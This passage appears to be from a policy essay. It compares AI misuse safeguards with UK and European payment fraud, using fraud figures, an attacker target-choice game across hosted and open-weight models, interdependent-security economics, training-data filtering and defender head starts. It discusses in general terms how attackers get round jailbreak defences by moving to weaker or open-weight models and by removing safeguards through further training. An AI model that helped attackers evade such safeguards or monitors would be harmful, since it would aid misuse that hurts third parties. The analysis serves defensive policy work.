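Britain's banks also check whether the name a customer enters matches the account that will receive the money. The check helps when a criminal pretends to be the customer's solicitor, but it can't expose a seller who uses their real name and never delivers. Scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else made up over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from dishonest recipients, such as fake investment firms, rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Banks count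 a loss only when the victim discovers it, so the 2025 figure includes some scams that began years earlier.

A probe can detect a request's subject without detecting its purpose, much as a bank can confirm who is paying whom without noticing that the payment is a mistake.

### Did total losses fall?

In Britain, losses from fraud that the account holder didn't authorise fell from £783.8 million in 2020 to £703.4 million in 2025, while losses from fraud that the account holder was tricked into authorising rose from £420.7 million to £576.4 million. Total losses rose by 6%, but prices rose by about a quarter, so losses fell in real terms. The number of cases rose by a third.

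Across the European Economic Area, fraud grew by 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion. As a share of all payments, it stayed at about 0.002%.

The increase in authorised fraud was almost twice as large as the fall in unauthorised fraud, but this doesn't show that displacement was complete. Copying cards and running a fake investment firm require different skills, and many of the people behind the new scams may never have stolen a card. Social media has also made it easier to find victims. UK Finance reports that 66% of authorised fraud cases begin online, though it has a reason to emphasise that figure because it wants technology companies to help pay for prevention. The record is consistent with substantial displacement, but we can't tell from it how much of the new fraud would have happened anyway.

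### One attacker, several targets

A small game makes clear what hardening a single target can achieve. An attacker can choose between several targets. Write Vᵢ for the value of what they get from target i, and Cᵢ for the full cost of getting it. The return is

Rᵢ = Vᵢ − Cᵢ

The attacker chooses the target with the highest return and gives up if every return is negative. Suppose target 1 is the best and target 2 the next best. If the defender of target 1 raises the cost of an attack by Δ, the attacker loses

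min(Δ, R₁ − R₂)

An attacker who can switch to another target loses at most the difference between the two targets' returns. If H₁ is the harm done with the original target and H₂ is the harm done with the alternative, total harm stays the same until Δ exceeds the difference in returns, then falls by H₁ − H₂.

In an invented example, A is the strongest hosted model, B is a weaker hosted model and C is an open-weight model. For simplicity, the harm equals the value of the help an attacker gets.

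| Model | Value of help | Cost of getting it | Attacker's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, strongest hosted | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B, weaker hosted | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| C, open-weight | 40 | 5 | 35 |

If A's provider raises the cost of attacking A from 40 to 45, the attacker pays the extra 5 and causes the same harm. If the cost goes above 50, the attacker moves to B, and the harm falls from 100 to 70. Raising the cost to 50,000 would not reduce the harm further. If B's provider then makes its model unprofitable to attack too, the attacker moves to C and the harm falls to 40. If only B's provider acts, the attacker continues to use A.

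By the standard used here, the outcome changes each time the attacker moves. But the two hosted providers together can prevent at most 60 of the 100 units of harm, because nobody can make a copy of C harder to use once the attacker has it.

Displacement can also make things worse for victims. In Europe, customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud in 2024 and about 85% of those from fraudulent transfers. When fraud moves from cards to transfers, customers therefore lose more than twice as much, even if the criminals steal the same amount. A jailbreaker who moves to an open-weight model can also no longer be seen by the provider, which might otherwise have closed the account or warned the police.

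The game probably overstates how easily attackers move between targets, because it assumes that they know the return from each target and can use all targets equally well. Some people will give up after failing on the model they know.

### Who has a reason to invest

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) explains why companies may spend too little on protection when one company's weakness endangers the others. In its main example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline.

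Suppose that protection costs a company c. Without it, the company suffers a disaster of its own making with probability p. A careless competitor also causes it the same loss L with probability q. If the competitor is careful, protection pays when

c < p·L

If the competitor is careless, protection pays only when

c < p·(1 − q)·L

The limit is lower because the company may suffer the loss anyway, and it can lose L only once. With p and q both at 20% and L at 100, the limit is 20 if the other company invests in protection and 16 if it doesn't. If protection costs 18, each company will invest only if the other does. Both investing and both refusing are Nash equilibria, but each company pays 18 if both invest and loses 36 on average if neither does. With four competitors that don't invest and independent risks, the limit falls to about 8.

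AI companies face a version of this risk because governments and customers may react to one company's failure by restricting all of them. After the Fable 5 dispute, for example, OpenAI limited its next release at the government's request. Displacement strengthens the pull towards either equilibrium because careful companies send attackers to careless ones, which raises the careless companies' p. Kunreuther and Heal also show that getting one or a few companies to invest can tip the others into investing too. In the two-company example, a rule binding only one company would be enough.

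The model covers only losses that the companies bear. Most of the harm from a weapon or a cyberattack would fall on others, so the companies may underinvest even if they coordinate perfectly. Payment companies had the same problem. Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that companies invested little in preventing online fraud because the losses were spread over many merchants, while a few powerful banks bore much of the loss from fraud in shops. The rapid spread of chip terminals in America after 2015 suggests that shifting liability to companies can lead them to invest in security, though the fraud figures show that the terminals didn't solve the problem.

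Timm and colleagues propose a common minimum standard for AI safeguards that would require every leading model to withstand known and easily found jailbreaks. They argue that developers could meet it with methods that competitors already use and have described publicly. In the game, such a standard would make B harder for attackers to use. Once A is well protected, this does more good than improving A further.

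### Other models and downloaded copies

An attacker who can't break the best-protected hosted models can try one more than a hundred times cheaper to break. The AI Security Institute has found that safeguard strength also depends heavily on whether a model's weights are open.

Open-weight models are a harder problem than weak hosted ones. Someone who runs a copy doesn't have to run a monitor with it, and further training can remove the protections in its weights. In late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the leading hosted ones by some months, so a hosted model's safeguards can keep a particular ability from attackers only until an unguarded open-weight model has it too. By then, the hosted model can usually do more, and its safeguards still cover those newer abilities.

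How much that lead matters depends on the task. Leading models completed 9% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% about two years later. At that average pace, a model six months behind would complete about ten percentage points fewer, which would inconvenience an attacker but hardly stop one. But in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete a task meant for experts with over ten years of experience. Someone who needed that task done could not have relied on an earlier model instead.

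The best reply to the argument from displacement is that if only the strongest models can give the decisive help, H₂ is close to zero and protecting those models prevents nearly all the harm. This reply is most convincing for long, difficult work, such as finding new weaknesses in well-defended software, and much weaker for answering scientific questions. In 2024, the institute first tested a model that beat biology PhD holders on its question set. Open-weight models that are only months behind the leaders should have passed that level by now, unless their developers withheld the knowledge.

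No published figures show how many blocked attackers switch models. AI companies report only the misuse they find on their own services. A shared count of attempts and incidents, like the one British banks keep for fraud, would make it easier to detect attackers moving between hosted models, but it would not cover people who run their own copies of a model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can make an open-weight model less useful to attackers by removing dangerous material from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text related to biological threats, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then tried to teach the finished models the missing knowledge.

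The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods that modify a model after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An attacker who has the right documents may therefore need only a model that can read and reason well.

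These models were small, and the result may not hold for much larger ones, which can infer more from harmless science. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave papers on enhancing a virus out of the training data and still have a useful general model, but a model that knew too little about software to attack it would also be bad at programming.

Filtering and hosted safeguards make each other more valuable. Suppose filtering reduces the value of C's help from 40 to 15. If A is still easy to attack, the attacker uses A and filtering achieves nothing. If neither A nor B is worth attacking, filtering reduces the harm from 40 to 15. Filtering also makes B's safeguards more valuable, because driving the attacker from B to C now prevents 55 units of harm instead of 30.

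Filtering works only if every open-weight model of similar ability lacks the knowledge. A single unfiltered model gives attackers an alternative again, and developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Giving defenders a head start

Even if attackers will eventually get a powerful model, a developer can give defenders access first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (GameSec 2026) analyses this as a two-level Stackelberg game. The developer commits to a release schedule, which determines how capable the attacker and the defender are at each point in their own contest.

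In the paper's model, the defender's success depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, not on how capable both are. Releasing the same AI model to both at once can trap the defender in a race where both sides improve but neither gains an advantage. Releasing it to the defender first creates a protective gap. The developer chooses the length of this head start by weighing the protection against what it loses by delaying the general release. The paper argues that for AI models useful to both sides, who gets access first matters more than whether the model is released at all.

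Anthropic already gives vetted organisations a less restricted version of its model, which can give defenders a head start. Open-weight models limit that head start. If a developer reserves a hosted model for defenders for a year, but a comparable open-weight model appears after six months, defenders get only six months' lead. For the remaining six months, the restriction delays other honest users without holding back attackers who can use the open-weight model.

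Safeguards can extend defenders' head start past the general release. If attackers need two months to find a working jailbreak, defenders gain those two months, provided no open-weight model catches up first. Even a safeguard that eventually fails can be useful, because defenders can permanently fix software flaws in the meantime.

Defenders need to use the head start quickly, however. At the patching speed Allodi and colleagues cite, three months would protect at most about 68% of vulnerable computers, assuming owners patch at a steady rate. Defenders would first have to find the flaws and write the patches. A few months would probably help even less against biological weapons, because vaccines and better detection take much longer to deploy than a software update.
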